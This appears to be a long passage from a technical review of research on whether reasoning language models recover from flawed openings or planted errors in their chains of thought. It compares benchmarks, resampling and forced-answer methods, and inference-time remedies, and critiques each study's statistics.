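Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen2.5-7B flipped the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. A more neutral filler sentence prevented most of the sign flips, but the model's accuracy on intact solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was kept. Before testing recovery, the tester should check that the model can use the edited solutions when they contain no error.

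These checks are directly relevant to the altered solutions of Liao and colleagues, although neither paper makes the comparison. Garcia tested the same two models. When the steps were right but the answer line was wrong, the distilled model gave the answer on that line 98% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 73% of the time. The distilled model also lost more accuracy than Qwen3-8B in the experiment by Liao and colleagues. Late errors did little harm to the distilled model unless the text also stated an answer. On MATH solutions that ended in a boxed answer, late corruption cut its accuracy from 69% to 6%, but without the box, accuracy fell only from 54% to 51%.

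Liao and colleagues deleted the box, but the remaining line in their example starts with "Final Step" and ends with the result, so it could easily serve as an answer line. The distilled model also wrote only about 1,100 more tokens after the wrong result, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100 and recovered more often. Copying is therefore a likely explanation for much of the drop.

Garcia allowed at most 640 tokens for the answer, whereas Liao and colleagues prompted for an alternative and left room for a long trace. A model might start to rework the problem and then accept the wrong number after a faulty check. The simplest way to tell would be to count how many wrong answers equalled the planted number, but Liao and colleagues report accuracy and not this count. Another test would change a number in the middle of the solution, carry the mistake through all the later calculations and stop before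 the final result. If accuracy fell as much as before, the drop could not be due to copying a stated answer.

### LaBoR and the errors that two models missed

To test recovery without handing the model a finished solution, Liao and colleagues built a benchmark called LaBoR. It started with 100 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and a mathematics contest for AI systems. An automatic procedure then reduced it to 53 pairs of a question and a flawed first step:

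1. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model wrote up to eight first steps for each question. The researchers kept those that ended in "Alternatively", which left 667.
2. They made the model answer straight after each step and dropped the steps that led to a right answer, which left 495.
3. They let this model and its 14-billion-parameter sibling continue from each step. If either reached the right answer, they dropped the step, which left 301.
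4. They picked one step at random for each remaining question.

Eight open models then answered the 53 questions with and without the flawed step inside the thinking tags. Seven scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the flawed step. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had the best score, 47.2%, which did not drop. The models also wrote more tokens when they started from the flawed step.

These drops are much smaller than the 34 and 66 points in the altered-solution experiment, and smaller than the nearly 20 points that Luo and colleagues measured with prefixes from failed responses. One reason is that the questions are hard. A model that solves 30% of them without help can lose at most 30 points.

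The sample is also small, at 53 questions. Each question is worth 1.9 points, so the drops amount to about two to six questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 15 questions correctly, the difference between two runs under the same conditions has a standard deviation of about 5 points. No single drop is conclusive, and Qwen3-235B-A22B may have a weakness that didn't show up in 53 questions. The agreement among the other seven models is better evidence that flawed first steps do some harm, although these models all answered the same questions and several share a parent model.

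The filtering kept only first steps from which two related models failed to recover, so the benchmark measures how other models cope with those steps rather than how often models recover from ordinary mistakes. Removing easily corrected steps makes recovery look rarer than it is in general, and the procedure also tends to select questions that are hard from any starting point.

The filtering also does not establish that every first step contains an error, since some may be sound but unfinished. The paper prints two items with mistakes marked by people. In the first, point D lies between E and C, but the trace wrongly subtracts the length ED from CD instead of adding it. In the second, which is about colouring the edges of a 2 × 2 grid, one of the marked mistakes is a true assumption, that each small square shares two of its sides and not the other two. The other is a roundabout way of describing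 the edges as points in a graph. The second item therefore tests whether a model can finish after a slow start, much as a prefix from a failed response does. Anyone who reuses LaBoR should first have a mathematician mark the error in each item.

### Rescue and anchoring

In the cross-model experiments of Ballon and colleagues, one model starts a trace and another takes over. They stop the first model, called the initial model, partway through its trace and record its answer. If the answer is wrong, they give the partial trace to a second, usually stronger model, called the target. They then calculate two rates:

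$$\text{rescue rate} = P(\text{target is right} \mid \text{initial model is wrong})$$

$$\text{anchoring rate} = P(\text{target gives the same wrong answer} \mid \text{initial model is wrong})$$

Suppose the right option is B and the initial model chose C. The target rescues the trace if it chooses B and anchors if it chooses C. If it chooses A, it does neither, so the rescue and anchoring rates needn't add up to 100%.

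The target model either answers immediately or continues the reasoning first. The table shows the range, in percent, across pairs of Qwen3 and gpt-oss models.

| Benchmark and share of trace supplied | Rescue, immediate answer | Rescue, after continuing | Anchoring, immediate answer | Anchoring, after continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 20% | 20.8–34.1 | 42.9–68.1 | 27.5–50.7 | 15.3–33.2 |
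| GPQA Diamond, 80% | 16.4–24.6 | 25.5–50.3 | 50.2–66.1 | 30.1–56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, 20% | 13.9–29.5 | 46.4–69.4 | 28.3–42.2 | 14.2–23.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 80% | 9.2–23.9 | 21.2–45.4 | 56.6–74.8 | 40.2–60.3 |

Letting the target continue reasoning raised the rescue rate for every pair on both benchmarks, by 16 to 43 points when averaged over the cuts. The strongest target, gpt-oss-120b, had the lowest anchoring rates. A pipeline that passes partial traces from a small model to a larger one should therefore switch early and let the larger model reason further.

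The rates are harder to interpret as measures of recovery because they lack a question-only control. The questions the initial model fails are probably harder than average, so the target might miss many of them even without seeing the trace. A rescue rate of 50% would be poor if the target solved 80% of the same questions alone, but good if it solved 40%. Anchoring also needs a baseline, because GPQA Diamond has four options and a target that chose at random would repeat the wrong letter a quarter of the time. Two models may also independently choose the same plausible wrong option.

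Another problem with comparing the 20% and 80% cuts is that they involve different questions. The initial model may be wrong after 20% of a trace only because it hasn't finished reasoning, while the questions it still gets wrong after 80% are more likely to be difficult. The lower rescue rate at 80% could therefore come from harder questions as well as from more bad reasoning. A tester could separate these causes by using only questions that the initial model gets wrong at both cuts, and by reporting how often the target model solves them from scratch.

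### Whether size and training help

Larger models recovered better in the tests by von Recum and colleagues and copied wrong answer lines less often in Garcia's, but the results differed for another kind of disturbance. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took questions that a model had solved and inserted the first 20% of the model's trace for another question, either at the start of the reasoning or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original trace. The model then had to return to the original question.

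Li and Goyal tested 15 open models. To compare them fairly, they reported one set of results using only questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts. On these questions, the models recovered an average of 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. The table shows some of the mathematics results, with the average score on five benchmarks for comparison.

| Model | Benchmark average (%) | Recovery on shared questions (%) |
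|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

Benchmark scores did not predict recovery. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Larger size did not help either, since recovery fell from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B.

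Training seems to matter more here. LIMO-32B, QwQ-32B and AM-Thinking-32B all started from versions of one 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, yet their recovery rates differ by up to 50 points. DeepMath and DeepScaleR are versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning, and both recovered over 20 points more often than their parent. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better recovery, because AM-Thinking-32B had it too. In controlled training experiments, Li and Goyal found that models distilled from a teacher with poor recovery also recovered poorly, even when they trained only on the teacher's correct traces, which can lack any example of recovering from an error.

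Li and Goyal's test measures resistance to distraction, because the inserted text is reasoning about another problem and need not contain a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted the start of an unrelated trace and found little harm, but they replaced only one step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a trace about another question from the test set. The longer insertion probably explains some of the difference in results. Better mathematical ability should help a model spot a false equation, but it won't necessarily help the model return to the original question after reading correct reasoning about a different one.

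LaBoR also suggests that fine-tuning can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its recovery from errors. Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B, both fine-tuned from the same distilled model, scored much higher than that model when they were not given the flawed step. When given it, they lost about 9.5 points each, compared with 3.7 for the distilled model. The difference is only about three questions, so it needs confirmation on a larger set. It may also arise because a model that solves more questions from scratch has more correct answers to lose.

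*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined errors that models made on their own and checked whether they still reached the right answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, thinking models made more logical errors (51.1% of responses against 41.4%) but recovered from them more often. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that the paper classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often. Natural errors are closer to everyday use than planted ones, but thinking and ordinary models make different mistakes, and one group's mistakes may be easier to correct.

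### The limits of testing closed models

The APIs of closed models generally don't let outsiders write inside the thinking tags. Liao and colleagues tried to work around this with OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by putting the flawed first step in the user's message and telling the model to treat it as its own earlier reasoning. The results did not follow the pattern of the open models, which the researchers attribute to the format. The closed models may also have been better at recovering, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

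In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models often adopted a result with altered digits when the user's message presented it as their previous thinking. The test used only six word problems and a small set of arithmetic questions. Putting the error in the user's message also makes it hard to separate a model's ability to correct itself from its willingness to accept what a user says.

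A tester can estimate how much an error's placement matters by running an open model twice, once with the error inside the thinking tags and once with the same error in the user's message. If the two scores are close for several open models, putting the error in the user's message becomes a more informative test of a closed model. The test is still indirect, because the closed model may have been trained to treat users' claims differently.

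The studies with controlled access to the trace cover only open models, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B, so outsiders have little direct evidence about whether the strongest closed systems of 2026 recover from errors inside their reasoning. The developers of those systems can run these tests, and a useful report would give the planted errors, the accuracy without them, and the share of wrong answers that match each error. Outside testers can still plant errors in documents or tool results that the model reads during a task. This measures how far the model trusts outside material, which may matter just as much in use, but it doesn't show whether the model would catch the same mistake in its own trace.

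## Finding the step at which a trace goes wrong

A tester who plants an error knows where it is. When a model fails by itself, someone has to find the error in the trace. Researchers use three procedures:

- Marking: a person or another model reads the trace and marks the first step that commits it to a wrong path.
- Resampling: the tester cuts the trace at successive points, has the model write many continuations from each, and looks for a fall in the share of right answers. This share, the success rate below, is an estimate of the prefix value.
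- Forcing an answer: the tester cuts the trace at successive points, makes the model answer at once, and looks for the point where the final answer appears and stays.

Studies that use marking tend to place errors early in a trace, while studies that use the other two procedures tend to stress what happens later. They disagree partly because the procedures can pick out different points in the same trace.

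### Three marks on one trace

Here is an invented problem: "Maya and Tom have 15 marbles altogether, and Maya has 9 more than Tom. Tom sells his marbles for 7 cents each. How much does he get?" Tom has 3 marbles, so the answer is 21 cents. Suppose a model solves this 60% of the time, and one of its failed traces goes like this:

| Share of trace written | Text just added | Success rate when resampled | Answer when forced |
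|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (nothing) | 60% | 105 cents |
| 20% | Maya has 9 of the 15 marbles. | 50% | 105 cents |
| 40% | I need Tom's share first, then the price. | 50% | 63 cents |
| 60% | Tom has 15 − 9 = 6, so he gets 6 × 7 = 42 cents. | 40% | 42 cents |
| 80% | Check: 9 + 6 = 15, so that fits. | 10% | 42 cents |
| 100% | The answer is 42 cents. | 0% | 42 cents |

A judge would mark the error at 20% of the trace, where the model misreads "9 more than Tom" as "9". This misreading lowers the success rate by only 10 points, because the model often rereads the question and corrects itself. Forcing an answer places the error at 60%, where 42 cents first appears. The success rate falls most at 80%, where the model checks the total but not the difference between the two children, and accepts the result.

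A tester could look for the first fall in the success rate instead of the largest, which in this trace would give the same answer as the judge. But small falls are hard to detect. With 32 continuations per point, the difference between two estimates near 50% has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a 10-point fall can't be reliably distinguished from sampling error. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points takes about 200 continuations per point.

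### Marking the first wrong commitment

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, the researchers divided each trace into segments of a paragraph or more and had another language model, GLM-4.7, find the earliest segment with an "erroneous assumption, unjustified leap, or improper simplification" that severely restricts the later reasoning. Minor arithmetic slips don't count. An error that does count is a thinking trap if later checking fails to undo it.

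The researchers found traps in 89% of 484 wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. The share was 92.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 80.2% for gpt-oss-120b, with two mid-sized models in between.

The high share is partly a result of the method. The count covers only failures, and most wrong answers come from some first mistake that later steps build on. The judge also had the right answer, so it could identify the trace as a failure. Its instructions were to "identify exactly one trap", although they allowed an empty reply. Two people reviewed 100 of its judgments, with 93% agreement, but they were checking the judge's labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently.

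The 89% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of successful traces in which the same judge finds a wrong commitment. The paper doesn't give that share, but its counts for a larger set of traces allow a rough lower bound. On 200 of the problems, exactly three of the four models were right. After filtering, 591 traces for these problems remained, of which 313 had a marked commitment. Only one model failed on each problem, so at most 200 of the 313 ended in a wrong answer. The other 113 or more ended in the right answer, and they make up at least 29% of the remaining traces that did.

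In those traces, the judge had labeled the model as having escaped. While preparing training data, the researchers also discarded 406 traces in which the final answer was right but the judge had marked no escape. Either the model corrected itself in a way the judge missed, or the marked step mattered less than the judge's label implied. The researchers discarded another 270 traces that had a wrong answer but no marked commitment.

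The first fifth of the trace contained 44.4% of the traps, more than twice the share an even spread would give, though more than half came later. Two features of the method shift the measured positions toward the start. The judge had to choose the earliest candidate, and the position is a share of the whole trace, including everything the model wrote after the mistake. A misreading at token 2,000 is 20% of the way through a 10,000-token trace, but it would be 50% of the way through if the model had stopped at token 4,000.

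Early commitments were also easier to escape. When the researchers cut traces after the commitment and resampled the rest, 16% to 20% of continuations succeeded if the commitment was in the first fifth of the trace, compared with 10% to 11% if it was in the last fifth. Some of this difference probably comes from the position of the cut, since a later commitment requires a later cut. In failed traces, the average success rate falls as the cut moves later, wherever the error is.

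### Following the success rate

In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that errors come late, and used it to justify a training method based on short openings. They tested two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on 500 mathematics questions. For each question, they cut one right and one wrong response at successive tokens, up to token 512, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut.

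When the Qwen model continued from the first four tokens of a response, it succeeded 85.7% of the time for right responses and 86.1% for wrong ones. The two rates stayed close up to about token 16, then separated. Llama's success rate from right responses rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% at token 512, while its rate from wrong responses fell substantially. Ji and colleagues concluded that right and wrong responses open in much the same way and that most errors occur in later steps.

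Neither result shows where the errors occur. Before the first token, right and wrong responses have the same empty prefix, so their success rates must be equal. Sixteen tokens are barely enough for "To solve this problem, we first need to find", and when Ji and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per question, many began with identical words. The prefix dominance trap experiments use far longer openings. The first 15% of a 10,000-token trace is 1,500 tokens.

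The later separation is also unavoidable. In traces that end in a wrong answer, the average success rate can never rise as the cut moves later, for the reason given with the fixed-prefix tests. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that in traces that end in a right answer, it can never fall. The gap between the two averages therefore widens whether the errors are early or late, and only the places where it widens fastest can help locate them.

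Individual traces are much less regular than the averages. Bachmann and colleagues measured the success rate along right traces for AIME 2024. They divided each trace into 20 pieces and generated 128 continuations at each cut. The table gives the percentage of right traces with each feature, for four of their six models. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

| Model | A fall of 30 points or more | A rise of 40 points or more in one step | Under 5% until just before the end | No single step down of more than 10 points |
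|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41 | 55 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 37 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 62 | 14 | 42 |

All of these traces ended in the right answer, but in many the success rate fell by 30 points or more along the way. A large fall is therefore not enough to show that a trace has gone wrong for good.

The success rate can also fall without a mistake. In one printed trace, Qwen2.5-7B has to minimise a quantity that depends on the sides of a box. It applies a standard inequality, which gives a true lower bound that is too weak to solve the problem. The success rate drops sharply, then recovers once the model writes that two of the sides must be equal. In another trace, setting up and solving most of a system of equations barely changes the success rate, while substituting the result to get the second unknown raises it a lot. A person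 would expect the opposite, so a reader's sense of which step is difficult is a poor guide to where a model is likely to fail.

The last column overstates how uneven the traces are. Near a success rate of 50%, the difference between two estimates, each from 128 continuations, has a standard deviation of about 6 points. Even if a trace's true rate stayed at 50% throughout its 19 steps, the estimates would show a fall of more than 10 points at some step more than half the time. The thresholds of 30 and 40 points are large enough to avoid this problem.

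Traces that stay under 5% until just before the end show a different kind of failure. Their answers are right, but the reasoning went wrong or made no progress. Bachmann and colleagues attribute these traces mostly to lucky guesses, and one from Qwen3-0.6B includes a statement that its answer is a guess. A tester who looks for faulty steps only in traces with wrong answers will miss these cases.

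### Forcing an answer along the way

In their study of partial traces, Ballon and colleagues also made each model answer after every tenth of its own trace. With no trace, the models scored 30.8% to 42.3% on GPQA Diamond and 40.4% to 50.4% on MMLU-Pro. With the full trace, they scored 49.0% to 73.1% on GPQA Diamond and 61.1% to 79.4% on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace, except for Qwen3-8B, whose score fell at the end because of the boxed answers described earlier.

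Forced answers show what the model can answer without further reasoning, while resampling shows what it is likely to answer in the end. Forced answers therefore don't show that the outcome stays open until the last third of a trace. Over all of a model's traces, correct and incorrect, the average success rate from resampling is the same at every cut. A model that solves 70% of its questions could have a forced-answer accuracy that climbs from 40% to 70%, while its average success rate from resampling stays at 70%.

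On GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of answers changed from right with an empty trace to wrong with the full one, as did 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro. These changes don't always show that the trace led the model away from an answer it had good grounds for, because GPQA Diamond has four options and some of the initial right answers were guesses.

A finer version of the procedure forces an answer after every sentence. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They located the sentence that produced the largest rise in the model's confidence in an answer, and called it the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary usually came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Google's gemma-4 and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Sentences after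 the boundary often raised doubts or rechecked the result, but barely affected the forced answer.

These sudden jumps are compatible with the gradual rise that Ballon and colleagues found, because the average over many traces rises smoothly if each trace jumps at a different point.

A model can commit to a right answer as abruptly as to a wrong one, so commitment alone doesn't indicate an error. But in a failed trace, the error behind the final answer should normally be at or before the boundary, which narrows the search. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. The answer changed in 39% of runs when the altered numbers came before or at the boundary, and in 5% when they came after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first version also removed all the text after the boundary, while the second kept all the text before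 it intact.

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. As described, that filter would exclude most failed traces, so the model may settle on wrong answers at different points from the ones reported.

### When resampling and forced answers disagree

Forced answers can also miss the sentence that changes the outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) give an example from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace begins with the idea that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front, so the right answer is 19.

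Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. The success rate declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switches to a plan of converting the number to decimal and then to binary. Forced answers did not reveal this switch, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

The same difference appeared across 20 traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten problems. Sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect on eventual answers by comparing continuations that followed the original sentence with continuations in which the model had replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", mattered more than calculations. A plan largely determines which calculations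 follow, so its effect appears in eventual answers as soon as the model writes it, but in forced answers only after the model has carried it out.

A wrong plan should behave the same way. Resampling can detect the damage as soon as the model adopts the plan, whereas forced answers may not show it until many sentences later. The main analysis covers only one model and ten problems, which is limited evidence for ranking sentence types, but an appendix applies the methods to other reasoning models.

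### Removing the marked step

If a marked step causes the failure, restarting just before it should work better than restarting after it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* tests this, using the same amount of computation for each kind of restart. The table shows the percentage of restarts that reached the right answer.

| Model | Just before the predicted trap | At a later self-check | At a random point |
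|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

For gpt-oss-20b, removing the predicted trap worked more than twice as often as restarting from a point where the trace already expressed doubt about earlier steps. This fits the idea that a wrong commitment is hard to undo while it remains in the text.

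But the test doesn't separate the effect of the trap from the effect of cutting early. The self-checks come after the trap by definition, and so do most random points if the trap is early. In failed traces, earlier cuts give a higher success rate on average even when nothing special happens at the cut. The fair comparison is a restart from a failed trace at the same token position, chosen without regard to any trap.

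The test also lacks a comparison with starting from scratch. If gpt-oss-20b solved these problems 18% of the time from an empty trace, cutting the trace before the trap would only restore its original chance of success. More than 80% of the restarts still failed, either because the problems were hard or because the model made the same mistake or a different one.

The predicted positions were imprecise too. They came from a small model that the researchers trained to locate traps as part of a method for restarting traces. When it detected a trap in test traces, it picked the exact segment 29.1% of the time and came within three segments 55.3% of the time. It was exact in 66.1% of cases with at most 10 segments, but in only 5.5% of those with more than 60. Cutting at the true position might therefore help more than the table shows.

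### Whether the errors come early or late

The early and late findings conflict less than they seem to. The trap findings come from models that write long traces, where "early" means the first fifth. Ji and colleagues used ordinary models and followed each response for at most 512 tokens, and their "later" steps begin after about token 16. In a 512-token response, an error at token 80 is therefore in the first fifth but also well past the openings that Ji and colleagues found to be alike. The rising accuracy in the study by Ballon and colleagues measures when answers become available, so it does not bear on this conflict.

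For long traces, the most plausible reading of this evidence is that many damaging mistakes start early but do not settle the outcome when they occur. The work of Subhnil and colleagues points the same way, since they found that the success rate in failed traces usually fell below 0.1 for good only at a late step. But they did not mark wrong commitments, and the study of thinking traps did not measure the success rate just before and after each one. Deciding the matter requires both measurements on the same traces:

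1. Collect right and wrong traces by one model for the same questions.
2. Have a judge mark the first wrong commitment in each trace, or none, without seeing the correct answer or knowing whether the trace succeeded.
3. Resample just before and just after each marked step, with the same total token limit as the original traces.
4. Do the same around an unmarked step at the same token position in another trace for the same question that ended the same way.

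In a wrong trace, the success rate starts at $p$, the model's chance of success from scratch, and ends at 0. The share of that loss that occurs at a marked step is

$$\text{share of loss} = \frac{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}}{p}$$

In the invented trace, the misreading accounts for (60 − 50)/60, or 17%, of the loss, and the faulty check for (40 − 10)/60, or 50%. Estimating the share for a single trace takes hundreds of continuations, but eight from just before the step and eight from just after it would be enough per trace to estimate an average over several hundred traces.

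If the marked steps are mostly early and account for most of the loss, with losses well above those at unmarked steps, then early errors determine the outcome. If they are early but account for little of the loss, the model usually still has a good chance of recovering, and the larger problem is in its later checks. Mostly late marks would support Ji and colleagues. Correct traces are also needed, because a judge who marks wrong commitments in them almost as often as in failed ones is not identifying what makes a trace fail.

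## Correcting a bad opening while the model is running

Four remedies for a bad opening work without changing the model's weights. A program can prompt the model to check its work, drop weak openings before generating full traces from them, cut a trace back and resample, or share findings among several traces. The table lists these remedies roughly by setup effort, followed by a related method that does change the weights.

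| Remedy | What it needs | Tokens used in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "wait" | Permission to write into the trace | One trace, perhaps a longer one |
| Early selection | A model that scores openings | 28–29% of the cost of 64 full traces |
| Restarting | A trained helper model and permission to cut the trace | 31% more than four plain traces |
| Sharing summaries | 8 to 32 traces that run together and can pause | About as many as the same number of separate traces |
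| Trained parallel paths | Fine-tuning | Two to eight traces and a summary |

Majority voting is a simpler alternative, in which the program samples several traces independently and takes the most frequent final answer. Independent traces have different openings, so one bad opening usually spoils only one vote. The more compute-intensive remedies should therefore have to outperform a vote that uses the same number of tokens, but the studies only partly make this comparison.

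### Prompting the model to check

Sun and colleagues found that openings from wrong responses lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points. When they added "wait" and "however" to the end of those openings, accuracy recovered by at most 9.2% (probably percentage points).

One likely reason is that reasoning models already write such words frequently. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 of them per response across 6,023 responses. "Wait" made up 37% of them, or about 39 per response, and 96% of responses contained it more than once. The model would often have soon written an extra "wait" anyway. Checking also finds nothing to correct when a weak opening contains no mistake.

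In practice, the bad openings aren't identified in advance, so a program would have to add the words to all openings. The words could then create needless doubt and turn some right answers into wrong ones. To measure the net effect, a tester should add the same words to a random sample of openings.

### Finishing only the best openings

Liao and colleagues proposed to judge openings before paying for the rest of the trace. They used a process reward model, which is a separate model trained to score individual reasoning steps. The method works as follows:

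1. Generate 64 openings of 512 tokens each.
2. Have the reward model score every paragraph, and take the score of the last one as the score of the opening.
3. Keep the 16 openings with the highest scores and discard the other 48.
4. Let the model finish those 16 traces, and take the most frequent answer.

They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

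| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 64 traces (%) | 83.3 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| Accuracy, best 16 openings (%) | 83.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| Tokens per question, all 64 traces | 766,000 | 838,000 | 917,000 | 461,000 |
| Tokens per question, best 16 openings | 216,000 | 234,000 | 254,000 | 140,000 |

Accuracy also held up in the other models. The small improvements here amount to one HMMT question and two GPQA questions, so they don't show that selection beats the full vote.

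Most of the saving comes from finishing fewer traces. If a full trace has $L$ tokens on average and an opening has $\ell$, then finishing $M$ out of $N$ openings costs

$$M L + (N - M)\,\ell$$

For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, $L$ is about 12,000. Finishing 16 traces uses 25% of the tokens needed to finish all 64, and the 48 discarded openings add another 3%. The reported token counts match this formula to the nearest thousand for every model and benchmark, which suggests that Liao and colleagues calculated them from the average trace length. If the selected traces were longer or shorter than average, the true saving would differ.

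Measuring the reward model's contribution requires comparing the selected traces with 16 traces chosen at random, because a smaller vote often gives the same answer even without the reward model. If 80% of a model's traces reach the right answer, a vote among 15 traces is right more than 99% of the time. However, Liao and colleagues report that, for the 32-billion-parameter model, selection with openings longer than 512 tokens consistently beat ordinary sampling. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

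Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with either of two 72-billion-parameter ones made little difference. A small reward model may be good enough, or the choice of openings may have little effect on the vote. Choosing openings at random would distinguish between these explanations.

The method suits reward models with limited input. Many open ones can read only about 4,000 tokens, which is enough for an opening but not a full trace. A later paper, *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026), favours learned signals from inside the reasoning model, which avoid the need to run a separate model. It justifies early pruning by claiming that a flawed opening inevitably leads to failure. That claim is too strong, since models in the fixed-prefix tests recovered from many such openings.

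### A method that keeps one opening

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) does almost the opposite. It has the model write a single opening of up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most likely token. It then finds the point in that opening where the model was least certain about the next token and samples 32 continuations from there, so all the votes share one opening.

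Continuing every trace from a single opening should be risky if the opening matters much. Suppose a question has two equally common kinds of opening, with success rates of 75% and 45%, and that all wrong traces give the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 31 independent traces would be right about 87% of the time. If all 31 traces continued from one opening, the vote would almost always be right with the 75% kind but right only 29% of the time with the 45% kind, for an average of 64%.

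In tests of three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, sharing the opening used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than generating 32 independent traces and did little harm to accuracy. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 4.0, and six of the nine were smaller than 2 points. Al-Khalili and colleagues also found that sampling from later points could give substantially better results than sampling from the start.

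These results are evidence against a strong lock-in within the first 2,048 tokens, but they are not conclusive. The fork may come early in the opening, when little has been decided. Many questions are also so easy or so hard for a model that a moderate change in its success rate would not change the vote.

Anyone who implements the method should check the sign in the confidence formula. As printed, it finds the point where the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens is lowest. That average is lowest when one token is far more likely than the rest, so the formula would select the point where the model is most certain.

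### Cutting a trace back and restarting it

Early selection judges openings before the model finishes them. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* introduces Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart (TAAR), which can also repair a finished trace. A 4-billion-parameter helper model reads the trace and predicts which segment contains the first wrong commitment and how likely the model is to escape from it. The researchers trained the helper on 3,661 of their marked traces, using resampling to estimate the chances of escape.

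The predicted chance of escape determines what happens next:

| Predicted chance of escape | Intervention |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | Leave the trace alone |
| Between 10% and 60% | Cut just before the trap and resample with the usual settings |
| 10% or less | Cut just before the trap and resample at a higher temperature, or add a sentence telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch |

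The table below gives average accuracy in percent over GPQA Diamond and four sets of competition problems. Each method started with four traces per question. "Plain sampling" is the average accuracy of those traces, and "reward model" means that a process reward model picked the best of the four.

| Model | Plain sampling | Reward model | TAAR | Extra tokens for TAAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48.9 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 33% |
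| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 64.5 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 20% |

Only the 4.6-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model is clearly larger than chance would explain. If a typical question has the same variance as a question the model solves 90% of the time, two independent runs of plain sampling would differ by about 1.6 points on this average. The gains of 1.7 and 1.5 points and the loss of 1.4 are about that size.

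The comparison also leaves out majority voting. TAAR uses enough extra tokens to generate about one more plain trace, and a vote over five plain traces might do better than the average of four. A vote over four TAAR traces might do better still, so the results don't show which method uses tokens more effectively.

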